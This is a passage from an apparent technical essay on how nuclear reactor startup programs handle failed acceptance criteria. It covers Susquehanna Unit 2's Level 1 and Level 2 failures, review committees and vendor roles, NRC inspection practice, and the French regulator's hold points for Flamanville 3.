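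Sheranko dates the failure to September 25 in the text and September 27 in the table of results. The table assigns the test to the condition near full power, and the plant first reached 95% on September 27, which favors the later date. But crews sometimes ran tests outside their assigned conditions, and this crew had a reason to. On September 20, cold water from the pump had raised reactor power from 67% to 75%. When an inspector asked how the plant would avoid exceeding its licensed power in the later test, the utility said it would control the power level for the test. The crew may therefore have run it well below full power, on either date.

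The plant reached 100% power on September 28, one to three days after the failure. Only the Level 1 rule could have kept it at lower power, because the last end-of-plateau review had finished on September 21 and full power was part of the next plateau.

Sheranko does not explain how the plant applied the hold. Engineers may have decided that a pump within its license limit was acceptable until the next outage, and treated that decision as the resolution. Managers may have considered full power a safe place to hold, although that would fit the definition poorly, since the plant had never operated there. There may also have been no hold.

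The failure led to repairs during the outage that began on October 27, when workers replaced the turbine's overspeed trip mechanism and several other parts, including the servo on its control valve. The utility planned to repeat all of the pump's tests afterward, including those it had passed. The exception was still open in the January 1985 report.

Meanwhile, crews had continued demanding tests. When they closed all the main steam isolation valves at full power on October 27, the smaller steam-driven pump started automatically and restored the water level. The larger pump was a backup for the same job, and after October 10 it had also developed oil pressure and vibration problems. It is therefore doubtful that this test was compatible with a hold over the larger pump's performance, although the log does not record that pump as unavailable.

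### Why a test limit and a license limit can differ

Sheranko does not give the reason for the startup test's tighter limit, but it is probably that a new pump that barely meets its license limit has no room to slow down as it ages. The late start used up about a quarter of the five seconds between the two limits. The plant could keep operating because it was still within the technical specifications, but the startup program required it to resolve the failure.

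Conversely, a plant can enter a license restriction on purpose, for a limited time, without failing any test. Disconnecting the breakers for the July 26 test put Unit 2 under a license restriction because the technical specifications called for redundant outside power supplies to the safety buses. Starting the test also put Unit 1 under restrictions, although it was running normally. The utility knew this beforehand and had noted the Unit 2 restriction in the procedure.

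Limerick Unit 1 had to reduce power because of a court order, not an equipment problem. According to Philadelphia Electric Company's *Limerick Generating Station Unit No. 1 Startup Report* (1986), the plant had reached 19% power and finished the tests for its first power plateau when an appeals court stayed its full-power license on August 16, 1985. Operators reduced power to below 5%. The court lifted the stay on August 21, and testing resumed the next day.

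At the Washington plant, one Level 1 criterion for water chemistry came from the license. The water's electrical conductivity, a measure of dissolved impurities, sometimes rose above 1.0 micromho per centimeter. Martin still counts the criterion as met because the license limited the number of days above that value, and the plant had stayed within the limit.

### Failures that are hard to classify

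At Susquehanna, a Level 1 criterion required that the turbine of the smaller steam-driven pump not trip in any start test, automatic or manual. Sheranko reports that the turbine tripped once during a manual start, which staff attributed to air in a control valve after maintenance. But the table of results shows no trips, and the report concludes that the system met all its criteria. Perhaps the staff did not count that start as a valid test. If so, the explanation is plausible, but a plant could excuse many failures by deciding afterward that a test did not count.

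Another problem involved a snubber, a device that lets a pipe move slowly as it heats up but restrains sudden movement. A snubber on the residual heat removal piping did not move during the expansion tests, and workers found that it had seized. A Level 1 criterion required pipes to be free to expand except where the design restrained them, but Sheranko does not assign this failure a level. Workers replaced the snubber, but retesting the new one could not show whether extra stress had already damaged the pipe. Engineers therefore also analyzed the effect of a rigid support and found that the heatups had caused no harmful fatigue.

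At the Washington plant, a radiation survey at 66% power found three unsealed openings in the drywell wall. The survey's Level 1 criterion required the plant to control people's radiation doses and the time they spent in radiation areas. Radiation levels at the openings were fairly low, and the plant kept people away and planned to seal the openings later. Martin reports that all the other data met the criteria, which suggests that these readings did not. Yet he also states that the plant met every Level 1 criterion through full-power testing. These statements can both be true if keeping people away was enough to meet the Level 1 criterion.

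### Enforcement after the blackout

The NRC's inspectors identified four violations related to the Susquehanna blackout, and the NRC discussed them with the utility at an enforcement conference on October 9, 1984. The violations concerned the utility's response to earlier mistakes, the failed independent check, the test procedure and operator training. None involved continuing the startup program after a Level 1 failure.

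The violation over earlier mistakes comes closest, because the utility had carried on with a known fault that it had only partly resolved. Operators had mistakenly opened the same kind of switch in June and October 1983, and each time a safety bus lost power. After the second mistake, the operations department reviewed the switch labels and judged them adequate. About 100 people received training on the event in January 1984, but the operator who prepared the July test was not among them. The NRC concluded that the utility had not corrected a significant problem effectively, as its quality assurance rules required.

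The NRC also sent other plants a notice that called the blackout a "significant degradation in the level of safety". In *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation*, Dircks asked the commissioners to classify the blackout as an abnormal occurrence, a category of events that the NRC reports to Congress.

Ignoring a Level 1 hold could also lead to enforcement, even if the plant met all its technical specifications. Susquehanna needed the NRC's approval before departing from the test program procedures described in its safety analysis report. If the hold rule was among those procedures, raising power during a hold would have been a violation in itself. Sheranko mentions no enforcement action over the late injection pump.

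## What happens after a Level 2 failure

Susquehanna Unit 2 had two clear Level 1 failures, the July blackout and the late injection pump. Level 2 failures were far more common, and the crew usually kept testing while engineers worked out what had gone wrong.

Staff wrote test exceptions for failures at both levels, but engineers could sometimes close the exception for a Level 2 failure without repeating the test. Sheranko notes that staff processed exceptions separately from test results, so they could presumably approve the results while work on an exception continued.

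### What the investigation looks for

Besides the measurements and the predictions, engineers had to check the plant itself and the conditions during the test.

The high pressure coolant injection pump, an emergency pump, failed a Level 2 criterion because of a real fault in the plant. On June 27, 1984, the pressure available at the pump's inlet was equivalent to 19 feet of water, below the Level 2 minimum of 21 feet. If this pressure is too low, water can boil inside the pump and damage it. Workers found a temporary startup strainer still in the suction line. After they removed it, the pressure rose to about 45 feet.

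In another failure, at about 40% power, the process computer's figure for reactor power differed from the indicated value by more than 2%. NRC inspectors attributed the difference to disturbances from the recirculation pumps, and the utility planned to repeat the comparison after adjusting the flow controls.

Checking the analysis can take longer, because different calculations may also give different results. When engineers calibrated the core flow instruments at about half power, these showed 90.9% of rated flow. A manual calculation gave 97.6%, General Electric's computer program gave 98.3%, and the utility's own program gave 97.0%. The engineers traced the spread to a starting assumption and different calibration constants, then adjusted the instruments to match the manual result. At 71% power, the instruments and the manual calculation agreed to within 0.3 percentage points.

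### A turbine that kept running too fast

An investigation can find a real defect and still miss the main cause, as happened with the reactor core isolation cooling system, the smaller of the two steam-driven pumps. When this pump starts, its turbine speeds up quickly and overshoots before the governor controls it. If it overshoots too far, a safety device trips the turbine, shutting it down, and the reactor loses the pump when it may be needed. A trip would have failed Level 1, so the Level 2 criterion limited the speed peaks to 4,809 revolutions per minute (rpm) to leave a margin.

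On June 24, the turbine exceeded its speed limit, reaching 5,167 rpm. Engineers found a damaged speed sensor, and workers replaced it. After inspecting the governor's linkage and its EGR, a mechanism that helps control the turbine's steam supply, they decided to continue testing. The turbine exceeded the limit again on July 11 and July 24. Workers then shortened the governor valve's stroke and replaced the EGR. After the first run with the new EGR, they made another adjustment and repeated the full set of tests.

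| Date in 1984 | Test at rated pressure | Highest speed peak |
|---|---|---:|
| June 24 | Water sent to the reactor | 5,167 rpm |
| July 11 | Water sent to the reactor, turbine cold | 4,913 rpm |
| July 24 | Water sent to the reactor, turbine cold | 4,900 rpm |
| August 5 | Water sent to the reactor | 4,480 rpm |
| August 18 | Water sent to the reactor, turbine cold | 3,936 rpm |
| August 21 | Water sent to the reactor, turbine cold | 3,959 rpm |

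The deeper repair lowered peak speeds in the cold starts by nearly 1,000 rpm. The damaged sensor was a believable explanation, so without the later tests engineers might have replaced it and closed the exception. The pump reached its required flow on time in every run, so checking only the Level 1 flow criterion would not have revealed the problem.

The plant went from heatup to 40% power between the first high reading and the deeper repair. On July 26, two days after the third high reading, the crew ran the loss-of-power test that turned into a blackout. According to Sheranko's log, the EGR was replaced after that date. The pump could probably have done its job during the blackout, but because testing had continued before the repair, its margin against tripping was smaller than the criterion called for.

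### Closing an exception without a repair

Many Level 2 failures did not lead to a repair. During heatup, for example, the air under the reactor vessel was as cold as 71°F in places, below the criterion's minimum of 100°F. Engineers resolved the exception with a letter in which General Electric accepted 70°F or higher, provided that the air moved no faster than 6 feet per second. The letter in effect lowered the limit, and the plant met the new one.

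The letter's number, GB-83-034, suggests that General Electric wrote it in 1983, before Unit 2 loaded fuel. If so, the vendor did not lower the limit to rescue a bad result, which would have been worrying, and the utility was probably testing against a limit it already had reason to think too strict. Changing a criterion for a safety-related test needed the NRC's prior approval, which may be why the old number stayed in the procedure.

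The letter also may not have applied everywhere engineers used it. Sheranko describes it as covering air next to the outside of the vessel's support skirt, the metal cylinder on which the vessel stands. Engineers cited it for the space under the vessel and later for the base of the shield wall around the vessel. The wording seems to fit the shield wall better. A revised limit needs as much care as the original, including a clear statement of where it applies.

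Some startup tests are meant to set the limit. The license gave only an initial setting for the switches that shut off the isolation cooling pump's steam line when steam flow is too high, and the startup tests were to determine the final setting. At least four exceptions concerned these switches, and engineers were still evaluating the setting in January 1985. Revising a limit this way is planned, so it raises fewer concerns than revising one after a failure.

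Engineers accepted the feedwater pumps' performance without changing the pumps or the limits. To test the pumps, the crew suddenly changed the flow demanded from one pump and watched its response. The Level 2 criterion allowed the flow to overshoot by up to 15% of the change. The pumps missed many of their Level 2 criteria at 39% and 71% power. At full power, all three pumps exceeded the overshoot limit, and one also missed its limit on the rate of response.

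Each time, engineers decided that the feedwater system as a whole responded well enough. This decision had some support, since the system did well in the separate tests of its water level control. But Sheranko does not say how large the overshoot was at full power or what the 15% limit was meant to protect. Without those facts, an outsider cannot judge how much margin the plant gave up.

One steam relief valve missed its criterion, but engineers judged that the result met the criterion's intent. After a relief valve closes, its discharge pipe should cool, and a pipe that stays hot may mean the valve is leaking steam. The criterion required the pipe to return to within 10°F of its starting temperature. During heatup, this valve's pipe started at 114°F and settled at 101°F, which was 3°F below the allowed range. The exception was sensible because a leak would have made the pipe hotter.

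The same reasoning does not apply to two valves that the crew tested at higher pressure on July 25. More than 12 hours later, according to the NRC's inspectors, one discharge pipe was still 45°F hotter than at the start and the other was 18°F hotter. The reactor scram in the loss-of-power test then ended the measurements. Staff wrote an exception, but Sheranko reports that the valves met all their criteria in the valve test and does not mention how engineers resolved the exception. Another pipe passed after starting at 207°F, the highest starting temperature. A criterion based only on the change in temperature could miss a valve that was already leaking when the test began.

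### Deferring the work

A deferral can improve the evidence if the later test is better. During heatup, two relief valves changed the position of the plant's steam bypass valves by 67% and 66%, just short of the required 68%. General Electric and the utility's engineers decided to retest the valves at rated pressure, where the crew could measure each valve's effect on the generator's output. In that test, opening a valve lowered the output by 41.6 megawatts on average and by at least 37.2 megawatts, so no valve seemed to have a serious blockage.

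Containment cooling took much longer. The air at the base of the shield wall was supposed to stay above 100°F, but the lowest readings during steady operation were 74.5°F at 39% power, 78°F at 38%, 82°F at 72% and 86.5°F near full power. Other places were slightly too hot. The flange of the vessel's support skirt reached 153°F against a limit of 150°F, and the area around one recirculation pump motor averaged 128.7°F against a limit of 128°F.

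Engineers added thermometers and wrote procedures for running the fans and coolers in a particular order. They postponed the main remedy, rebalancing the air flow, until the outage that began on October 27. By the time of Sheranko's report, workers had rebalanced the flow but the crew had not yet repeated the test. Most of these exceptions therefore still needed a retest months after the plant first reached full power.

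A deferred exception needs a deadline, and Susquehanna set its deadlines by stage of the test program. If an exception was still open at a plateau review, staff assigned it a completion date relative to the test plateaus. They treated exceptions from the earlier preoperational tests similarly. An NRC inspection list shows that the utility had to clear the exceptions for the high pressure coolant injection system before heatup, and those for the turbine controls and generator cooling before connecting the generator to the grid. Setting the deadline by when the plant first needs the equipment is safer than choosing a calendar date, which may fall before or after that point.

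Limerick's staff also carried open exceptions into later test phases. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Limerick Generating Station Unit No. 1 Report of Initial Plant Startup* (1986) declares the startup program complete but leaves the final closing of open items to a plant review committee, so an exception could remain open after the program ended.

### Why a program cannot stop for every miss

A program with many criteria will probably have some false failures even if the plant is sound. As an illustration, suppose there are 40 independent criteria and each has a 5% chance of failing when nothing is wrong. These are not measured rates from any plant. The chance that all 40 pass is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one false failure is therefore

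1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If every failure caused a hold, nearly nine in ten sound plants would have at least one unnecessary hold. To reduce that to 5% of plants, engineers would have to cut the false-failure rate for each criterion to about 0.13%. They could widen the limits, but that would also let more real faults through.

Having two levels eases this conflict. Suppose only 10 of the 40 criteria can cause a hold, and engineers set the limits for those 10 wide enough that each has a false-failure rate of 0.5%. The chance of an unnecessary hold is then about 5%. The other 30 criteria can keep their tight limits and their 5% false-failure rate. At least one of them would fail falsely about 79% of the time, but each false failure would lead to an investigation instead of a hold.

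Repeating a test also reduces false failures. If a criterion counts as failed only after two failures in a row, and the errors in the two runs are independent, its false-failure rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. With 40 criteria, the chance of at least one false failure drops from 87% to about 10%. But a badly calibrated instrument would probably cause a false failure both times, so a second test that uses a different method is better than repeating the first.

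Susquehanna had a procedure of this kind for control rod friction. If the pressure needed to drive a rod in varied by more than 15 pounds per square inch, the crew ran a different test of how the rod settled. At rated reactor pressure, 23 rods exceeded the first limit, and 22 of them passed the second test. General Electric accepted the remaining rod because it had missed only slightly and showed no sign of a malfunction. In two later scrams, that rod went in within 2.3 seconds, and its limit was 7 seconds, so the decision looks sound.

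The 87% figure assumes that the criteria are independent, which is unrealistic. Three similar feedwater pumps produced six exceptions in the second test plateau alone, and one faulty sensor can cause several failures at once. When criteria tend to fail together, the chance of at least one false failure is below 87%, but a single cause can make the plant appear to have many problems.

### How often plants missed each level

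The NRC's inspectors reviewed 36 test results from Susquehanna's second plateau. They identified at least 23 exceptions as Level 2, and the only Level 1 failure was the blackout. The plateau lasted about 33 days, so if every Level 2 exception had caused its own hold, a new hold would have started about every day and a half.

The total for the whole program was much larger. Exception numbers had reached 99 by August 8, before the plant first ran at 50% power. In January 1985, Sheranko listed only five groups of open items, including one about the late injection pump. Staff had evidently closed most of the exceptions, but the list does not show how many they closed by repair and how many by acceptance.

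These counts are a poor measure of how well the plant worked. One of the 23 exceptions was for procedure steps done out of order, and another was for a computer log that did not run automatically at midnight. But workers repaired 14 control rods that then passed their retests, and the inspectors mention only one exception from that test, for a faulty position reading on another rod. Staff can lower the count by fixing a problem before they write it up.

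Failure counts are also hard to compare between plants. Martin reports no Level 1 failures at the Washington plant through full-power testing, compared with two clear ones at Susquehanna. But the two plants classified some criteria differently, and not only those for the neutron monitors. For example, a control rod that took more than 7 seconds to go in during a scram would have been a Level 1 failure at Washington but a Level 2 failure at Susquehanna. A fair comparison would have to reclassify the failures under one set of rules. The startup reports describe failures test by test, which makes this possible but laborious.

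### Does accepting failures teach people to ignore them?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. They and their managers judged it acceptable, and each safe return made it easier to accept the damage again. Staff in a startup program that keeps accepting missed criteria could develop the same habit.

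False alarms encourage the habit. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the 40 criteria has a 2% chance of covering a real fault, which the test detects 90% of the time. With a 5% false-failure rate, only about 27% of failures would come from a real fault. Staff would be right that any given failure was probably false, but if they stopped investigating, they would miss the quarter or so that were real.

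The usual argument is that a Level 2 failure is hard to ignore because it leaves a written exception with a deadline and often a retest. Of these, Susquehanna's record best supports the retests. They showed that the repair of the isolation cooling turbine had failed and confirmed that removing the strainer had fixed the injection pump's inlet pressure.

The deadlines had mixed results. At the second plateau, engineers had switched four local power detectors out of use and planned to repair them at a later plateau. All four were still out of use at the third plateau. Two were still out of use near full power and were among the open items in January 1985. The plant had 172 such detectors, so the delay probably mattered little, but it shows that an exception could carry over from one plateau to the next without stopping the rise in power.

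Recording the failure is the weakest protection. NASA's engineers had also documented the damage to the shuttle's seals and discussed it in formal reviews. At Susquehanna, the summaries left out some failures. Sheranko describes the feedwater pumps' missed limits but concludes that the system satisfied its acceptance criteria. The NRC's inspectors recorded a Level 2 failure for oscillations in the controls of one recirculation pump, but Sheranko reports that the flow control system met all its criteria in every test. Engineers may have fixed that problem by retuning the controls, as they had planned, but someone who read only the summary would not learn that it had occurred.

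The system that treats radioactive gas from the condenser comes closest to the pattern Vaughan described. In Unit 2, the gas reaching its charcoal guard beds was too moist and flowed too fast. Unit 1 had missed the same design limits during its startup, and engineers were still evaluating both problems when Unit 2 missed them. Unit 2 reached full power with faults that the utility already knew about from Unit 1. The engineers were still working on the problems. They planned a modification to reduce the moisture and were using helium to search for air leaks. Releases of radioactive material stayed within the Level 1 limits.

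On balance, the record supports the reply where a retest had to succeed before staff could close the exception. It gives some support to the objection where engineers repeatedly accepted a miss without changing the plant or the criterion. It does not show that accepting misses made staff careless, and none of the violations the NRC cited after the blackout concerned an accepted Level 2 failure. The warning that staff most clearly explained away was the two earlier mistakes with the same kind of switch, which came from outside the startup tests.

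One remedy would be to let engineers accept a particular Level 2 failure only once. If it happened again, they would have to repair the equipment or justify a new limit before the next increase in power. Under this rule, engineers would have faced that choice for the feedwater pumps after the tests at 71% power, before the plant went to 100%.

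## Who can release a hold or change a criterion

A test director at Susquehanna could start a Level 1 hold on any shift by finding that a result had missed its limit. Ending the hold took longer because the utility had to approve a resolution, which went through two committees and then to the plant superintendent.

### From the shift to the superintendent

According to Sheranko, a shift test engineer ran the testing on each shift and chose a director for each test. The results, exceptions and proposed procedure changes then went to the Test Review Committee, a subcommittee of the Plant Operations Review Committee. The parent committee considered the same items along with the subcommittee's recommendation, and the superintendent made the final decision. Proposals to move to the next plateau followed the same route. Sheranko does not say who released a hold after a successful retest, but it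 was presumably the superintendent, because the superintendent also approved test results.

The Test Review Committee included the four utility supervisors who headed operations, the startup test group, reactor engineering and the plant engineering group. The operations supervisor chaired it, and the other members represented General Electric and Bechtel. These reviewers were less independent of each other than one might expect from the number of review layers. For example, the engineering department wrote the technical resolution of every exception and then voted on whether to recommend it.

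Quality assurance staff separately reviewed every test and its results. They were not members of the Test Review Committee, so they could object to a result but apparently could not vote on it.

Reviewers like these are useful only if they feel free to object. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026) concludes that employees in the quality assurance and supply chain departments at Palisades, a Michigan plant that Holtec International is preparing to restart, hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The NRC found no violations and expected other checks, such as independent verification of work, to keep the restart safe. Still, a plant with this problem could collect every required quality assurance signature with little real scrutiny of the work.

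### The reactor vendor's vote

General Electric had a vote on tests of the reactor systems it had supplied, and Bechtel had a vote on the other tests. General Electric provided two of the five members of each shift team and gave technical direction to the operators. Its employees could therefore help run a test, interpret the data and vote on the result, often using a criterion that General Electric had written.

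The argument for including the vendor is that its engineers know things the utility does not, such as why a limit has a particular value, how much margin it has and how the same equipment behaved at other plants. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *ESBWR Design Control Document* (2010) refers to more than 30 earlier startups of the company's reactors, while a utility may start only one or two. The NRC wants this knowledge in the program. Its staff evaluate how far the vendor takes part, including whether it reviews the test procedures, under the draft review guidance in the NRC's *Initial Plant Test Program* (1996).

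The drawback is that the vendor judges its own product. A failure may oblige the vendor to pay for repairs and can hurt later sales, and the vendor is also best able to explain a failure away. The utility partly offsets this, because it wants defects fixed before it accepts the plant. But both companies lose money while the reactor sits at low power. Both would also lose money if equipment broke, so they have good reason to stop for a fault that threatens immediate damage, but less reason to stop for a small loss of safety margin that may never matter.

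Sheranko does not give the voting rules. If each member had one vote and the majority decided, the utility's supervisors could have outvoted General Electric. In any case, the committee only made recommendations. General Electric's influence probably came more from its expertise than its vote. It could have explained its reasoning to the committee without voting, which would have kept most of the benefit and removed some of the conflict of interest.

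Later practice has moved toward giving the vendor approval authority. In GE Hitachi's plan for the ESBWR, a newer boiling water reactor, the vendor's site manager reviews and approves test procedures, changes to them and test results. The vendor also belongs to the coordinating group that approves hold points together with plant management.

### What a plateau review required

Before a plateau review at Susquehanna, the crew had to run every test scheduled for the plateau, and engineers had to analyze the results and get them approved. Every change to the test procedures also needed approval, and every exception had to be resolved. Quality assurance staff had to finish their own review, or someone had to write exceptions to document and resolve any problems. Staff recorded all this in a procedure, Startup Test 99, which also listed the tests approved for each plateau.

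A resolved exception could still need a repair or retest, due at a later plateau, so the review showed only that the utility had decided what to do about each failure.

The Plateau 1 review ended the day after the shutdown from outside the control room, the Plateau 2 review the day after the repeated loss-of-power test, and the Plateau 3 review the day after the turbine trip. The committees must have examined most results as they came in, but they had about a day to review some of the most demanding tests, and power could not be raised again until they decided.

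The NRC's draft guidance calls for a review of this kind but leaves the utility to choose who approves the results.

### Changing a test or its criteria

The superintendent could approve most changes to test procedures, but the utility needed the NRC's approval in advance for what Sheranko calls major modifications:

- dropping a safety-related test
- changing the objectives, method or acceptance criteria of a safety-related test
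- running a safety-related test at a power that differed from the planned level by more than 5% of rated power
- failing to finish the startup program before the core had produced 120 effective full-power days of energy
- departing from the administrative procedures or quality assurance controls in the safety analysis report
- delaying the program by more than 30 days while the plant was operating, or more than 14 days if power was above 50%

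An effective full-power day is the energy the reactor produces in 24 hours at full power, so at half power the reactor takes two days to produce it. The limits on energy and delay kept the utility from running the plant for long with its tests unfinished. The outage that began on October 27 shut the reactor down for 70 days, but it presumably did not count as a delay under the last rule because the plant was not operating.

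The utility could make a test stricter without approval. This is sensible, because nobody had to wait for permission to be more careful, but it is not always obvious whether a change makes a test stricter. Closing the main steam isolation valves at lower power, for example, puts less stress on the plant but gives weaker evidence about how it would behave at full power. The 5% rule avoids this problem by covering differences in both directions. Limerick's test at about 92% power instead of 100% would have needed approval under Susquehanna's rule.

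The rules for changing criteria did not distinguish between Level 1 and Level 2, so if a test was safety-related, the utility could not loosen even a Level 2 limit on its own authority. Yet its own committees could accept a result that missed the limit, and nothing on the list required them to ask the NRC first. For that one test, accepting the miss has much the same effect on the plant as loosening the limit. But the original limit still applies to the next test, so another miss will produce another exception. If engineers accept the same miss at several plateaus, they have in effect changed the limit without the NRC's approval.

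The plan for the ESBWR likewise assumes that license conditions will require the NRC's approval for major changes to certain tests. Under the plan, a utility that wants to load fuel before finishing the preoperational tests would have to ask the NRC's permission, list the unfinished parts of each test, justify the delay and say when it would complete them.

### What US inspectors check

NRC inspectors examine a sample of the tests. The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), written for a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor, has them choose at least four tests, read the procedures, watch the crew run each test, and evaluate the results. The NRC allows about 80 hours for each test.

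When a result misses its criterion, inspectors check that the appropriate managers have accepted a resolution and that the plant has completed any retest. The resolution may be a design change, a study by the manufacturer or a restriction on plant operation. The NRC calls such a failure a "test deficiency". It uses "test exception" for trivial errors such as misprints, a narrower meaning than that term had at Susquehanna. Inspectors also check that changes have not altered a test's basic objectives. If a change breaks a commitment in the safety analysis report, they check that the utility reviewed it under the federal rule on changes to a licensed plant.

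The NRC's *Startup Testing for ABWR* puts inspectors in closer contact with the people making the decisions. Inspectors read the test engineers' and control room logs every day and attend review committee meetings at least every two weeks, or whenever the committees meet if that is less often. There they can hear objections that never reach the final paperwork. It estimates that the inspection takes about 350 hours, or roughly nine weeks of work for one person.

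None of this gives inspectors a scheduled point at which they can stop the program. The utility does not have to delay a test until an inspector arrives, and inspectors may not ask it to. Inspectors examine the results after the utility has accepted them, when the reactor may already be at higher power.

The NRC does control some steps in other ways. Susquehanna needed a full-power license to go beyond low-power testing, and after the July blackout it needed the NRC's agreement to restart. At Palisades, Holtec stopped loading fuel in September 2026 because a fuel assembly tilted after workers placed it in the core. *Plan OK'd to Move Tilted Nuclear Fuel Assembly* (Hale, 2026) reports that the NRC approved a license amendment in October so that Holtec could move the assembly with custom equipment. Holtec needed the NRC's approval because of how it chose to fix the problem.

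Holtec has since finished loading the fuel, and the reactor was in cold shutdown on November 30, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The remaining steps include the first criticality since the refurbishment, then power ascension, but Holtec's published outline lists no power level at which the NRC must release the plant.

### Flamanville 3: a regulator that releases each step

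France's nuclear regulator set its own hold points for Flamanville 3, a pressurized water reactor of about 1,600 megawatts that the electricity company EDF built in Normandy. The regulator, then called ASN, became ASNR in 2025. *Décision no 2024-DC-0780 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 7 mai 2024* (2024) authorized EDF to commission the plant but required ASN's further agreement before first criticality, before exceeding 25% power and before exceeding 80%.

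| Step | EDF's request | Regulator's agreement | EDF took the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criticality | August 30, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | September 3, 2024 |
| Above 25% power | January 21, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | April 2025 |
| Above 80% power | December 2, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | December 2025 |

According to ASN's *Principales étapes suivant la mise en service du réacteur EPR de Flamanville*, the hold point at 25% power was mainly for checking the calibration of the reactor protection system. EDF had to show that the system was available and its settings were conservative, and submit the results of physics tests on the core. By the hold point at 80%, EDF would have finished much of the test program, so ASN could compare the results with the plant's safety case.

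For the 80% step, EDF also had to list any faults in important equipment that it had not fully corrected, justify leaving them and give a deadline for each. Susquehanna treated resolved exceptions similarly, but in EDF's case the regulator saw the list before EDF raised power. EDF had to submit a first version of the file after the tests at 60% power and update it after those at 80%, so ASNR could begin its review well before the final request.

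An internal EDF commission also judged whether the test results were acceptable, and EDF sent its report to ASN before first criticality. Until the reactor reached full power, ASN required EDF to report at least once a week on progress and on any tests that had revealed faults.

The regulator allowed each step without repeating the tests. It gave the same two reasons in ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CAE-047644* (2024), ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-006997* (2025) and ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025): EDF's evidence was satisfactory, and the regulator's own sample checks had found nothing that cast doubt on the next step. US inspectors also rely on samples. The main difference is that EDF could not raise Flamanville's power past the limit until a named official outside the company had signed the decision.

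ASN's agreement to first criticality could also lapse. If a new problem later threatened that step, EDF had to report the problem and its proposed remedy, and it needed a new agreement if ASN considered the remedy significant. EDF also needed a new agreement if faults found in later startup tests forced it to shut the reactor down for significant corrective work. Whether EDF needed a new agreement thus depended partly on the size of the repair, whereas the response at Susquehanna depended on whether the result had missed a Level 1 or Level 2 criterion.

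EDF was supposed to request agreement at least four working days before the planned date of first criticality. The request ASN cites is from a Friday, and the reactor went critical the following Tuesday. Either EDF had sent an earlier version or ASN did not insist on the full four days. For the 25% step, ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) dates the request to January 21, but the formal decision cites a letter of January 28.

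After ASNR agreed to the 25% step, EDF waited more than eleven weeks before using the permission. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville 3 full power delayed until autumn* (2025) reports that the reactor was offline for checks and maintenance from February until April 19, which probably explains the wait. ASN had set no expiry date for the permission. A long gap weakens any hold point, because work done in the meantime can make the test results out of date.

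The reactor reached full power on December 14, 2025, according to EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025). That was two days after the final agreement and 467 days after first criticality. The two power hold points account for at most 20 of those 467 days, or about 4%, counting from EDF's first request to the regulator's agreement. The true delay was probably smaller because EDF could keep testing below the limit while it waited, though the 20 days leave out the time EDF spent preparing its files.

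It is harder to tell how much safety the hold points added. In its review of 2025, ASNR judges that EDF conducted the startup tests well. ASNR had sent inspectors specifically to check the test that cut off all outside power, the kind of test that caused the blackout at Susquehanna. But EDF reported a significant number of safety events that year. Most involved operating teams that had not followed the plant's operating rules, often because they lacked control over how the equipment was set up. The files for the hold points dealt mainly with equipment and test results, so ASNR depended on separate inspections to find such problems.

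The regulator agreed to all three steps at Flamanville, so no refusal kept the reactor at lower power. The hold points may still have changed EDF's behavior, since a company that expects an outside review has a reason to fix faults before it applies.

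## Other nuclear programs that grade their responses

Other programs have used two levels of criteria but with different responses from Susquehanna's. In the vibration tests for a later General Electric design, the responses stay close to the original definitions. At Vermont Yankee, which raised its licensed power in 2006, the plant had to stop raising power if a measurement exceeded Level 2 and reduce power if it exceeded Level 1.

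### Vibration tests in the ESBWR

GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy sets two limits on the vibration of piping and critical components in the ESBWR. The lower limit is the vibration engineers predict. The upper limit comes from the stress a part can bear for the life of the plant without failing from fatigue, which is cracking under repeated loads that are each too small to break the metal. Radiation keeps people away from many of these parts when the reactor is at power, so remote sensors measure the vibration in steady operation and during disturbances such as a turbine trip.

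If the vibration exceeds the prediction, engineers investigate, and testing may continue. If it exceeds the stress-based limit, operators must put the plant "or affected system" in a safe condition while engineers promptly resolve the problem. The definitions at Susquehanna and Limerick mention only a hold for the plant. Holding only the affected system could avoid delaying the rest of the plant, if the reactor can run safely without that system.

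The ESBWR plan does not use two grades for every test. Susquehanna had two limits for the movement of heated pipes, but GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy describes a single tolerance around the predicted movement. It also combines the ban on growing oscillations and the usual decay ratio limit of 0.25 into one criterion for the feedwater and pressure controls. The plant's owner is supposed to define the categories of criteria, and the response to a failure in each, in a startup manual.

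One new test would warn of an unstable core earlier than Susquehanna's did. Starting at 20% power, engineers would determine the core's decay ratio each time the reactor first reached another 5% step. A rising ratio would show, before any oscillation grew, that the core was becoming less stable. But GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy gives no ratio at which the crew should stop, so someone would have to decide during the ascent how large a rise to accept.

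### Raising the power of an operating reactor

A power uprate is a license change that lets a reactor produce more heat. The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006) describes three kinds. The smallest is an increase of less than 2%, which better measurement of reactor power can justify. A "stretch" uprate is typically up to 7% and needs no major modifications. An "extended" uprate can reach 20% and usually requires significant changes to equipment such as turbines and pumps. For an extended uprate, the NRC expects the utility to review the original startup tests, including every test done at 80% power or more, and either repeat them or justify leaving them out.

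Entergy wanted to raise the heat output of Vermont Yankee, its boiling water reactor in Vernon, Vermont, by 20%, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. The steam dryer was a concern because vibration from faster steam had cracked dryers at other plants after power increases, and loose pieces could damage safety equipment.

Vermont Yankee's dryer had no sensors, so Entergy had to infer the stress in it from measurements on the four main steam pipes. *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station Technical Specification Proposed Change No. 263* (2005) describes the method. Strain gauges measure how much the pipe walls stretch as the pressure inside fluctuates. A strain of one millionth corresponds to about 3.9 psi. An acoustic model converts pipe pressure into pressure on the dryer, and a structural model converts that into stress.

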